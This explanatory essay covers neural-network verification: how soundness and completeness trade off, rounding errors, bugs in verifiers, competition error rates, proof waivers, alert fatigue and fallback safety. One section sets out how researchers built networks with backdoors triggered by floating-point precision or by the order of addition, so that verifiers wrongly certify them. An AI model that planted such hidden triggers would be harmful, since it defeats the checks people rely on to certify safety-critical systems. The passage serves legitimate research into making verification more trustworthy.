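Suppose there are 100 candidate networks, of which 80 satisfy the property and 20 violate it. The incomplete verifier proves 50 of the 80, and the complete one proves all of them. For comparison, a third verifier returns "unknown" for every network, and a fourth searches for counterexamples and returns "proved" whenever it finds none. The fourth finds counterexamples for 15 of the 20 violating networks and misses the other five.

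| Verifier | Good accepted | Good rejected | Bad accepted | Bad rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound but incomplete | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Sound and complete | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Always "unknown" | 0 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| "Proved" if the search finds nothing | 80 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

The complete verifier accepts 30 more good networks than the incomplete one, but neither accepts any bad networks.

The complete verifier also produces a counterexample for each of the 20 bad networks. Under the rule, this does not change what the certifier accepts, because the incomplete verifier had not proved those networks either. The counterexamples would still be useful to the engineers, because with the incomplete verifier they may have 50 rejected networks and be unable to tell which 30 are good.

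Maleki and colleagues note that nobody can observe the set of wrongly rejected inputs directly, but its size can be bounded. The share of inputs that the verifier proves robust is a lower bound on the share that are robust. An attack, which searches for counterexamples, gives an upper bound, because any input on which it succeeds is not robust. In their test on images of digits, the lower bound was 36% and the upper bound 48%, so at most 12% of the images were robust but unproved.

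A verifier can improve a great deal without changing which programs are accepted. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) describes a verifier for industrial control programs that run on cheap open-hardware boards. An earlier set-up reported arithmetic overflows that could never happen, because it assumed that a sensor reading could be any number that fits in a machine word. Real readings have only 10 bits. Restricting the tool to that range changed 54 wrong "unsafe" results to "unknown" and none to "proved". Programmers no longer have to investigate those overflows, but a certifier who accepts only proved programs would still reject all 54.

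The verifier that always answers "unknown" has a perfect safety record in the table, and similar programs exist. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that AI models write to check the work of AI agents. It classes a program as "all-reject" if the program rejects every test case for its task, including the correct ones. In one batch of 222 programs, between 68 and 75 were all-reject, depending on the experimental condition, and they produced more than 93% of all the false rejections. They also caught every bad case, but the benchmark gives no credit to any checker that always gives the same answer.

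These programs don't prove anything in the mathematical sense, but the same lesson applies to verifiers. If we judged verifiers only by how many bad components they let through, we could not tell a good one from one that does nothing. So even if completeness adds no safety, it still has value, which appears in the "good accepted" column.

### Two kinds of error

Accepting a bad component and rejecting a good one correspond to the two errors a statistical test can make. Their usual names, "false positive" and "false negative", often cause confusion in this field because authors disagree about what counts as positive. For Maleki and colleagues, a positive is a robust input, so rejecting a good one is a false negative. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, call the same error a false positive. Meng and colleagues also call it a false positive when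 they define soundness, but earlier in the same survey they use "false negative" for a counterexample that isn't real. Calling the rejection of a good component a "false alarm" avoids this ambiguity.

In most tests, making one of these errors rarer makes the other more common. A doctor who lowers the threshold for diagnosing a disease will miss fewer cases but misdiagnose more healthy people. A sound verifier does not have this trade-off. Tightening the bound L takes more computing time, but it removes false alarms by bringing L closer to l*. It never leads to a bad acceptance, because L never drops below l*.

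A verifier can also remove false alarms by giving up soundness, and then the trade-off returns. In the table, the search for counterexamples rejects no good networks, but it accepts five bad ones. Whether that is better than the incomplete verifier depends on what each error costs. Let B be the cost of accepting a bad network and R the cost of rejecting a good one. The search costs 5B and the incomplete verifier costs 30R, so the incomplete verifier is better if

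5B > 30R, or B > 6R.

If a bad network can cause a crash, B is probably far more than six times R. If the worst outcome is a web page that fails to load until somebody fixes it, B may well be less than six times R.

The complete verifier has neither cost. It is worth using if its extra computing costs less than 30R. According to the fourth premise, R covers money, delay and lost performance, but no harm to anyone on board.

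### Why soundness ranks above completeness

Specialists in avionics software agree that soundness comes first. Urban and Miné, whose work Airbus partly funded, start from the same undecidability that leaves tools such as Astrée inconclusive on some programs. Designers have to give something up, and the survey lists three options:

- full automation, so that people have to help with the proofs;
- generality, so that the tool handles only some programs;
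- completeness, so that the tool raises false alarms or sometimes fails to finish.

Urban and Miné treat soundness as a requirement for all formal methods, although they admit that real tools are often sound only under stated assumptions.

They then look at which formal methods engineers use on avionics software and conclude that soundness and automation are desirable. They don't mention completeness there, but automation depends on leaving few cases undecided, as do the cost savings on Airbus's list. In the work they describe, solvers automatically proved 95% of the conditions that arose in checking individual functions, and the other 5% needed help from engineers.

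Meng and colleagues apply the same ranking to neural networks. They call soundness "more essential" because a verifier has to prevent what it claims to prevent, and they report that recent tools commonly sacrifice completeness to stay sound and handle larger networks. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a tutorial talk, applies one such method, abstract interpretation, to networks that estimate the distance an aircraft needs to brake.

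The American standards institute NIST has turned the ranking into a pass mark. NIST's *SATE V Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria* disqualifies a program analyser for a single incorrect finding, but requires findings for only 60% of the relevant places in the code, on at least one test case and one type of weakness. For the next round, NIST raised the figure to 75% and still allowed no incorrect findings. NIST examined two tools in that round, including Astrée, the analyser that Airbus used, and both passed.

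These criteria are stricter than soundness as defined here, because a finding may also report that some code is faulty, and those reports have to be correct too. NIST puts soundness first, but the percentage requirement also sets a minimum amount of useful output, so an analyser that made no findings would fail even though it was never wrong.

Outside safety-critical work, many programmers reject the ranking. In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues complain that people sometimes dismiss unsound tools without asking how well they work. They judge a tool by the errors it misses, the computing it needs, and the time users spend on it, including time spent on false alarms. They consider it meaningless to ask whether soundness is good or bad without naming the application.

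They expect unsound tools to come first in almost every field, because such tools are easier to build. This happened with programming languages. The type systems of C and C++, which catch certain mistakes before a program runs, were deliberately unsound for speed and convenience. Java, a widely used language with a type system intended to be sound, arrived only in the mid-1990s. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto from 2015, goes further and calls it the "dominant practice" to treat soundness as an engineering choice. It finds unsoundness in every practical tool that analyses whole programs with reasonable precision and speed.

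The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Urban and Miné are writing about aircraft, and Xie and colleagues agree that users of safety-critical software will accept slower and less convenient tools for the sake of soundness, because one missed bug could be catastrophic. In the terms used above, Xie and colleagues think B is much larger than R in an aircraft but often isn't in other software.

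However, ranking soundness above completeness does not show that completeness adds no safety. The ranking means that a designer who cannot have both should give up completeness. Someone could accept that and still believe that a more complete verifier would prevent accidents, for example because they doubt that the fallback is as safe as the network it replaces.

People who want more complete verifiers often have aims other than preventing bad acceptances, and the argument doesn't address those aims. Maleki and colleagues object that a single incomplete verifier underestimates how robust a network is. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* recommends complete verifiers for comparing training methods more accurately, because they can settle inputs that an attack and an incomplete verifier both leave undecided. Even Astrée's developers, who accepted false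 alarms from the start, wanted any remaining list of doubtful operations to be "very small", as Blanchet and colleagues put it.

### When the property itself is wrong

A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) explains that verifying a chip means relating two mathematical models, one of the chip and one of what its designers intended. If the second model is wrong, a chip with a flawless proof can still be dangerous. The book argues that nobody should let the word "verified" create a false sense of security, and suggests that knowingly misleading claims about critical systems should perhaps be a crime.

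A network can be locally robust and still unsafe. Szász and colleagues' definition of local robustness requires the label to stay the same for all nearby inputs, but not to be correct. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and makes the same mistake on every slightly altered picture of it, satisfies the property. An incomplete verifier might fail to prove this, but a complete one would succeed. Kwiatkowska and Zhang avoid the problem by requiring the true label, though their definition still covers only pictures close to the ones somebody chose to check.

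Urban and Miné call for verifying broader properties that describe how a network behaves in all circumstances, including on unexpected inputs such as the readings of a broken sensor. Writing such properties is hard even for conventional software. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015) reports a case study in which the researchers spent most of their time working out the properties, expressing them mathematically and stating assumptions about the physical environment. They found that requirements are "often incomplete or even wrong".

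Reference answers can be wrong too. When NIST reviewed the output of Astrée and the other analyser, it found thousands of mistakes in its own list of the errors the test programs were supposed to contain.

A more complete verifier doesn't correct a bad property, and it can increase the number of dangerous components in use. Suppose that 8 of the 80 networks that satisfy the property are dangerous in a way the property doesn't cover. The complete verifier proves that all 80 satisfy the property, so the certifier accepts all 8 dangerous networks. The incomplete verifier proves it for 50, and if the dangerous networks are no easier or harder to prove than the rest, about 5 of those 50 will be dangerous. About one accepted network in ten is dangerous in either case, but about three more dangerous networks enter service when the certifier uses the complete verifier.

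## Whether a tool's "proved" can be relied on

The set argument assumes that every "proved" is true. For bound propagation and branch-and-bound, this is a theorem, but only in exact real arithmetic. A certifier has to rely on a verifier's output about the network that will run in the aircraft. Both are computer programs that round numbers and may contain bugs. If the verifier wrongly returns "proved", the accept-only-if-proved rule lets a bad component through.

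### Rounding and the order of addition

Networks normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent 2²⁴ (16,777,216) and 2²⁴ + 2 but not the odd number between them, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms:

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 = 1.

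Double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, gives 1 both times.

Each neuron adds up many weighted inputs, and engineers rarely fix the order of addition. The order varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs the network processes at once. On parallel hardware, it can change between runs.

Many verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász and colleagues point out that this guarantees only that the bounds contain the exact real-number output. The deployed network's output differs from that number and may fall outside the bounds. They call a verifier "theoretically sound" if its results are correct for the exact network and "practically sound" if they are correct for the deployed one.

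They prove that interval analysis is practically sound if the deployed network always adds in the same order and the analysis uses that order and the same precision. But if the order can vary freely, the interval for some sums leaves out a possible result. Sorting the numbers by size before adding them doesn't help. They suspect that finding the order that gives the most extreme result is NP-hard, which would make practical soundness require much more computation than theoretical soundness.

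### Networks built to mislead verifiers

Szász and colleagues tested this by building networks with a backdoor, a hidden part that switches the network to wrong answers depending on the computer it runs on. They added a "detector" neuron to a classifier of handwritten digits. The neuron's inputs were constant, so its output was a sum of fixed numbers. One detector computed 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, or the same sum with 2⁵³, to detect the computer's precision.

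Three other detectors responded to the order of addition. The hardest one for verifiers adds 512 ones, then a large number ω (2⁵³ in double precision), and then subtracts ω. Adding from left to right gives 512. If ω comes first, rounding discards each 1 as it is added, so the total is 0 and the backdoor activates. A verifier that adds from left to right never rounds, so it calculates exactly 512 and its bounds exclude 0.

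The classifier labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in normal operation and 0.11% with the backdoor open. One of the order-sensitive networks, run with the same software library on the same graphics processor, scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten.

The team then ran eight well-known verifiers, six of them complete, in ten configurations. Since each backdoor could make nearly every answer wrong, a configuration failed if it proved any of the first 100 test images robust.

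| What opens the backdoor | Configurations that passed, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0 |
| Order of addition, easy version | 10 |
| Order of addition, medium version | 4 |
| Order of addition, hard version | 0 |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four passes on the medium version to luck, because some tools compute wider intervals or add in an unusual order and so happened to include the bad output. The hard version is the most debatable failure, since none of the eight environments they tried triggered that backdoor. They still count it as a failure, arguing that nobody can list every order in which a complicated system might add.

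Somebody has to sabotage a network to produce these results, because ordinary training is very unlikely to create a neuron that adds 2²⁴ and then subtracts it. In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding usually changes the output only slightly. Linear bounds show that the example network's output is at most 1, which leaves a margin of 0.5 below the limit y ≤ 1.5. Single-precision rounding introduces errors of only about one part in ten million per operation. The danger is greater where the margin is tiny or where the certifier can't trust whoever supplied the network.

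Avionics engineers can also remedy the problem by fixing the processor, the precision and the order of every addition, then using a verifier that follows them exactly. The operator of a large data centre may not be able to do this. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions of this kind, and DO-333 already requires applicants to describe and justify such assumptions.

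### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier can also be wrong because a programmer made a mistake. Linear bound propagation uses the line (v − l) · u / (u − l) as an upper bound on ReLU(v). Suppose the programmer leaves out the first l and types v · u / (u − l). For the example network, with l = −1 and u = 1, the bounds become

ReLU(x) ≤ x/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ −x/2.

They add up to y ≤ 0, and the tool "proves" the false limit y ≤ 0.5.

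A user would have trouble noticing an incorrect "proved". A tool that returns "violated" can also supply an input that anyone can run through the network to check the result, but most tools supply nothing comparable to support a "proved".

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

The annual verification competition gives the best public record of such mistakes. With 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown" and a penalty of 150 for a wrong one, a tool that guesses, and is right with probability p, gains on average only if

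10p − 150(1 − p) > 0, or p > 93.75%.

A tool scores 10 points less for answering "unknown" than for answering correctly, and 160 points less for a wrong answer. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 16 times as large, and the ratio should be far higher for an aircraft.

The organisers usually don't know the correct answer, so they count a "proved" as wrong only if another tool submits a valid counterexample. A false proof that nobody refutes earns 10 points. One benchmark in Ladner and colleagues' report contains 200 properties of vision transformers, a type of image classifier. Its designers had removed the cases where a standard attack found a counterexample. A tool named ACT "proved" all 200, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. On another set of image classifiers, ACT proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT's 77 extra proofs on the first benchmark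 may be right, but it would get the same score for false proofs that no other tool refuted.

Rounding also complicates the checks. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that met the conditions to within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. Since 2026, the submitted input must lie exactly within the region, and the organisers compute the output in one fixed software environment. If that output misses the conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that proved the property. Their calculation also uses floating point, so it can't determine whether the closest cases are counterexamples in exact arithmetic.

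Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong result in the main part of the competition. The official count combines false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, but only a false "proved" could put a bad component into service. The detailed results partly separate the two kinds of error. If the property is true, the wrong answer must be "violated", which is harmless under the rule. If the property is false, a result counted as wrong is either a false "proved" or a correct "violated" without a usable counterexample.

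| Tool | Wrong results | What the detailed results reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Mostly or entirely invalid counterexamples |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | At least 65 concern false properties; kind of error unclear |
| nnenum | 58 | Kind of error unclear |
| SuperSimple | 14 | All concern false properties; kind of error unclear |
| ACT | 10 | Three wrong "violated" answers; seven errors on false properties |
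| SobolBox | 2 | Probably false proofs |
| CORA | 1 | Concerns a false property; kind of error unclear |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Kind of error unclear |

Agate's huge error total comes from a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples, according to its developer. The bug would have endangered nobody. SobolBox is more worrying, though it made only two errors. It samples inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and answers "proved" if no output it found breaks the property. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The method is much like the counterexample search in the count of 100 candidates. In the competition, 204 of SobolBox's proofs stood, and both of its errors were on properties that other tools had refuted.

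The tools other than Agate gave 180 wrong results. At least ACT's three were harmless, so at most 177 were false proofs, compared with 12,948 proofs that nobody refuted. The known rate of false proofs is therefore at most about 1.4%. The true rate may be higher, because some of the unrefuted proofs may be wrong.

### Benchmarks with known answers

A better test uses properties whose answers the designer knows in advance. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the SAT ReLU benchmark from logic puzzles. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or c", and it has a solution if some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. Manino generated 50 puzzles that have a solution and 50 that don't, and turned each into a small ReLU network with one input per variable.

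ReLUs can express such puzzles easily. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when all three variables are false and 0 when at least one is true. A verifier may also try values between 0 and 1, so the network needs a second check that each input is exactly 0 or 1. It can use x − ReLU(2x − 1), which in this range is zero only at those two values. In the benchmark, a counterexample is an input that passes both kinds of check, so one exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

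Ladner and colleagues report that four tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, got all 100 puzzles right. CORA got 99 right and one wrong. All 14 of SuperSimple's mistakes were on puzzles that have solutions.

The other benchmark, SoundnessBench, comes from α,β-CROWN's developers. They planted counterexamples in some of its 60 cases and designed them to be hard for standard attacks to find. An unsound tool that would normally escape detection because nobody can refute its proofs is more likely to be caught here.

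| Tool | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Wrong | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 7 | 0 | 530 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 0 | 1 | 440 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 39 | 0 | 210 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 46 | 0 | 140 |

α,β-CROWN gave the most correct answers but finished behind Vibecheck because of its single error. A certifier who accepts only proved components would rank the tools differently again. CORA left 46 cases undecided, yet it proved as many properties as α,β-CROWN did. The 45 violations that α,β-CROWN found would not have changed what the certifier accepted, but its one error would have done so if it was a false proof.

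Even on these two benchmarks, the organisers judged answers by comparing tools and checking counterexamples. They plan to explore scoring against the known answers. That would catch more false proofs, but no finite set of tests can show that a tool is sound on every network.

### Whether complete tools are riskier

Complete verifiers are likely to make more mistakes than incomplete ones because they have more to do. An incomplete verifier may pass bounds through the network just once. A complete one also has to split the problem into cases, keep track of them, carry constraints between neurons and often call a general-purpose optimisation program. If it wrongly drops a single case, the result it reports as proved may be false.

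Complete verifiers also decide the closest cases, where rounding matters most. The limit y ≤ 0.99999999 is false for the example network, whose largest output is 1. A program that stores this limit in single precision rounds it to 1, and linear bounds then "prove" the false limit. Interval analysis would safely have returned "unknown" because its upper bound is a loose 2.

The evidence only partly supports this. Szász and colleagues also tried an older attack, which exploits numerical errors inside the verifier. It misled three complete tools, but not two other complete tools or the two incomplete ones. The researchers attribute the failures to optimisation, which complete tools do not have to use. Both complete and incomplete tools failed the hardest tests that the researchers designed themselves.

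In the competition, however, a simple tool was wrong more often than a complex one. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal, incomplete verifier, gave 14 wrong results and 1,551 correct ones, while α,β-CROWN, among the most elaborate tools in the field, gave one wrong result and 3,164 correct ones. Complexity creates opportunities for error, but years of testing seem to matter at least as much.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, which wrote most of it. The verifier combines bound propagation, optimisation and branch-and-bound. It came second in the competition, with 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0. Unlike most of its rivals, it gave no wrong results. Only four other tools (PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright) also gave none.

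That record doesn't rule out rare errors. Vibecheck produced 1,947 proofs in the main part of the competition. If each proof had an independent 1 in 650 chance of being false, and every false proof were caught, a tool would still produce that many with no errors found about 5% of the time.

### Checking the verifier

A stronger safeguard is to make the verifier supply a proof that a separate program can check. For the limit y ≤ 1.5, the proof could list the two halves of the input range, an upper bound of 1 on y for each half, and the arithmetic behind each bound. The checker would confirm that the halves cover the whole range and that the arithmetic is right. It would not need the verifier's code for choosing where to split the range, so it could be much smaller and easier to trust.

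If a bug then produced a false proof, the check would fail and the user would treat the result as "unknown". The bug would not lead the certifier to accept a bad component, though the applicant might lose a good one. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs in the competition as a longer-term goal, and NeuralSAT's developers are among those who have published methods for generating them. A checker that reasons about exact real numbers would still miss the effects of rounding in the deployed network.

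Another approach checks the verifier's mathematics once, for all networks. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a tool that does this for bound propagation. A developer writes the rules for computing bounds in a small special-purpose language. The rules for DeepPoly, a widely used method, take 20 lines. ProveSound then uses an automatic logic solver to check whether any rule can turn correct incoming bounds into incorrect outgoing ones. For the mistyped ReLU rule above, the case l = −1, u = 1 and v = 1 would expose the error, because the rule gives an upper bound of 0.5 but the neuron outputs 1.

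Experts previously wrote these soundness proofs by hand for each new method. ProveSound automates that work, but it checks the rules and not the large software libraries that implement them, so a programmer could still mistype a rule that had been found correct. ACT includes a less demanding check on the code itself, which runs the network on sample inputs and looks for outputs outside the computed bounds. ACT still gave ten wrong results, so such checks don't catch every error.

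### What one false proof costs

The first premise therefore holds only approximately for real tools, and this can reverse the comparison between verifiers. Take again the 100 candidate networks, 80 good and 20 bad, and suppose that the complete verifier wrongly proves one of the bad ones. It now accepts 80 good networks and one bad one, while the incomplete verifier accepts 50 good ones and no bad ones. If B is the cost of accepting a bad network and R the cost of rejecting a good one, the complete verifier is better only if

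B < 30R.

Where a bad network can crash an aircraft, B is probably far larger than that, so the certifier should prefer the incomplete verifier despite its 30 unknowns. If the incomplete verifier had the bug instead, the complete one would be better on both false proofs and unknowns. A certifier should therefore check a tool's record of false proofs before considering how many cases it decides.

Doubts about soundness also change how engineers should combine verifiers. Maleki and colleagues' tool accepts an image if any one of its verifiers proves it robust, which is safe as long as all of them are sound. If two verifiers each wrongly prove 1% of bad networks, independently of each other, accepting a proof from either lets through about 2% of bad networks. Requiring proofs from both lets through 0.01%, but also rejects every good network that either verifier leaves undecided.

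Real verifiers are less independent than that. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN compute their bounds with the same software library, and all ten configurations that Szász and colleagues tested failed on the same two backdoors.

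## When rejecting a good component costs safety

The argument that completeness adds no safety can fail in three ways even if every "proved" result is true. A certifier may accept some components without a proof. Engineers may change the design or the property to suit a weak verifier. Whatever replaces a rejected component may be more dangerous.

### Waiving the proof

To grant a waiver is to accept a component without the proof that the rule requires. A certifier may be tempted to grant one because the applicant has spent years on the design and everybody knows that many unknown results are false alarms.

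In the count of 100 candidate networks, the incomplete verifier proves 50 of the 80 good ones. It leaves the other 50 networks undecided, and 20 of those are bad. Suppose the certifier waives the proof for one in ten of the undecided networks and in effect picks them at random. The expected numbers are

0.1 × 30 = 3 good networks and 0.1 × 20 = 2 bad ones.

The certifier now accepts 55 networks, two of which violate the property. The complete verifier prevents those two acceptances because it leaves nothing undecided, and a certifier is much less likely to waive a demonstrated fault than an inconclusive result. If accepting a bad network does harm B and rejecting a good one does harm R, the waivers avoid 3R of harm but add 2B. They are therefore worthwhile only if B is less than 1.5R, and no aircraft component comes close to meeting that condition.

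A certifier can get most of this benefit without a complete verifier. The counterexample search in the same count finds faults in 15 of the 20 bad networks. If the certifier runs it on the undecided networks, 35 remain undecided, five of them bad. Waiving one in ten of those 35 then lets through an average of 0.5 bad networks.

Some companies have a formal procedure for requirements that nobody has shown to hold. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, attaches explicit checks to each requirement. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) explain that Waymo's engineers assess the safety risk of every requirement that has not passed. If they judge the risk to be above "very low", they track it until it is resolved. Such waivers are not random, but their safety depends on how well people can judge an undecided case.

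### How well people judge undecided cases

In *Automated Error Diagnosis Using Abductive Inference* (2012), Dillig, Dillig and Aiken tested this with 11 C programs of 66 to 363 lines. Each contained one assertion that an automatic analyser could neither prove nor refute. Five had a real bug and six were correct. The researchers hired 56 professional programmers through a freelance site and excluded seven who failed simple control questions. About 24 people judged each program by hand.

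On average, 33% of the programmers gave the right answer, 51% gave the wrong one and 16% could not decide. They took about five minutes per program. For each of the five real bugs, between 46% and 60% of the programmers who looked at it dismissed it as a false alarm, with an average of 53%. When the report really was a false alarm, only 32% recognised it as one, so these programmers were more likely to clear a faulty program than a correct one.

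If reviewers with the same error rates judged the 50 undecided networks, they would do worse than choosing at random, waiving the proof for about 11 of the 20 bad networks and 10 of the 30 good ones.

Certifiers would probably do better than these programmers, who had never seen the code before, earned $40 for the whole session, and faced no danger if their answers were wrong. Five bugs are also a small sample. But a hundred lines of C are much easier to read than the weights of a neural network.

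The same study tested an added program that helps when the analyser can't finish a proof. The program works out the smallest missing fact that would complete the proof and prompts the user to check that fact alone. In one example, the assertion depends on four variables, but the user has to check only whether one of them, j, is at least n when a loop ends. With this help, users answered 90% of the questions correctly, and the average time fell to under a minute. They wrongly dismissed real bugs only 8% of the time. At that rate, reviewers would let through between one and two of the 20 bad networks, even though the analyser itself was no more complete.

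In a large neural network, however, the missing fact might concern thousands of neurons at once, and a reviewer would find it no easier to settle than the original question.

### Alarm fatigue

People may also become less careful after seeing many false alarms, as Kästner and colleagues suggested about programmers who fixed only the definite errors. The largest body of evidence comes from hospitals, where software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. According to the review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these warnings, depending on the healthcare system, with a median of 87%.

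Clinicians can be right to override an alert. The review describes a medical centre whose software produced an average of 48 alerts for each patient admitted. The centre later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, so staff were right to ignore most of them. The danger was that staff could easily miss the other four or so alerts per patient. The centre withdrew the software and redesigned it to use more selective criteria. The number of alerts fell by 75%, and clinicians accepted the new version more readily.

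*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used health records to test two possible causes of alert fatigue. Clinicians may have too much to take in at once, or they may stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a study in which the acceptance rate dropped by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit. This does not prove that the extra alerts caused the drop, because a patient who triggers many alerts may also trigger more irrelevant ones. In a British study, nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported being less vigilant than those who received fewer than ten, but *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that the study relied partly on self-reports.

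Air traffic control provides evidence against the idea that false alerts make people careless. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks surrounding 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. The alerts came from five control facilities, and 47% were false. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts did not miss more of the true ones or react more slowly. They had often acted before the alert sounded.

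That last finding may explain why the controllers coped so well. They could see the conflict for themselves on a radar display, so they did not need to trust the alert. When a verifier cannot decide whether a network satisfies a property, the certifier has test results but no comparable way to see whether the property holds.

If the certifier never grants a waiver, the incomplete verifier again lets through no bad networks, so a defender of the argument can reply that waivers are a failure of enforcement. But refusing waivers is harder with an incomplete verifier, because the certifier has to turn away 50 applicants with no evidence against any of them, knowing that many of their networks are good. With a complete verifier, the certifier turns away 20 and can show each of them a fault.

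### Designing for the verifier

The comparison between verifiers also assumes that engineers submit the same networks and properties to both. Suppose they have only interval analysis, which leaves y ≤ 1.5 undecided for the example network when x runs from −1 to 1. They could use a better method, but they could also change the network or the property.

One option is to shrink the region. For x between −0.75 and 0.75, each neuron outputs at most 0.75, the bounds add up to 1.5, and interval analysis proves the limit. The fallback must then handle a quarter of the original range, although the network never exceeds 1 there.

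Another option is to relax the limit to y ≤ 2, which interval analysis can prove over the full range. But if some piece of equipment can safely take at most 1.5, the proof no longer ensures that the equipment is safe. An engineer might later retrain the network so that it outputs 1.9, and it would pass verification.

The engineers could also replace the network with one that always outputs 0.5. Any verifier can prove that its output stays below 1.5, but it is a poor substitute for a network that computes the absolute value. In practice, designers make smaller sacrifices, such as losing some accuracy by training a network to be easier to verify.

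None of these changes is always a mistake. Waymo's managers deliberately limit where and when a new version of the software may drive, cap the number of miles it drives, and release it gradually. Favarò and colleagues give dense fog as an example of a condition that the managers can exclude until they have more confidence in the cars. Shrinking the region this way reduces risk as long as whoever drives in the fog instead does so more safely. A weak verifier could even improve safety by leading engineers to build smaller networks that they can test more thoroughly, while a strong one might lead them to build larger networks.

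A complete verifier does have a clear advantage when a network needs repair, because it supplies a counterexample. Given x = 1 for the false limit y ≤ 0.5, engineers can see how far the output exceeds the limit, add training examples near that input, or fit a limiter. (Fixing one counterexample may leave others, so they have to run the verifier again.)

After an "unknown", developers can't tell whether to work on the network or on the proof. Dillig and colleagues note that users may have to repeat all the reasoning the tool completed to find where it got stuck. One of their test programs came from chroot, a standard Unix utility, and one of the researchers needed about half an hour to establish that the tool's report was a false alarm, although three lines of the code could have confirmed the missing fact.

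Certifiers can prevent some of the harmful responses by having people other than the designers write the property and the region, and by fixing both before anyone runs a verifier. A weak verifier would then lead to more rejections but not weaker properties. Whether those rejections are harmless depends on the fallback.

### When the fallback is more dangerous

Rejecting a good network does no harm if the engineers have another proved network that does the job equally well. Otherwise the fallback takes over, and people are exposed to its faults instead. The best figures on this come from road traffic, because the usual fallback there is a human driver, and human drivers' accidents have long been recorded.

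*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), from the American research organisation RAND, summarises *The Enemy of Good*, an influential report in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled road deaths in 500 possible futures. In one, Americans could buy self-driving cars from 2020, when the cars were only 10% safer than the average driver. The cars improved with experience, became about 90% safer by 2035, and had saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators held the cars back until 2040, when they were nearly perfect, and the cars had saved 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any of the 500 futures.

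These are projections, and the early one has already failed, because nobody could buy such a car in 2020. They also depend on the assumption that cars improve faster when they drive more. A network in an aircraft would normally stay as it was when the authority approved it, so an early start would bring no such gain. Gustav Markkula of the University of Leeds told Professional Engineering that early cars might cause new kinds of accident and turn the public against them, even if they crashed less often than people. Kalra accepted that a backlash could stop the industry altogether and thought the best time was probably somewhere between the two extremes. (Kalra's husband ran a company that developed autonomous vehicles. RAND disclosed this and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.)

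By 2026 there were real accident figures. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. At that rate, human drivers would have had more than five times as many injury crashes over the same miles.

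The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reached a similar result from a smaller and earlier sample. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and finds 81% fewer injury crashes. For all crashes that a person would normally report to police, the reduction was 68% overall, 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

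Neither comparison is exact. Electrek points out that half of Waymo's crashes in the insurers' study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human crashes, and slower crashes injure fewer people. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so miles driven by older versions may be weak evidence about the current one. Still, the difference is very large, and these problems would have to account for all of it before human drivers looked like the safer fallback on city streets.

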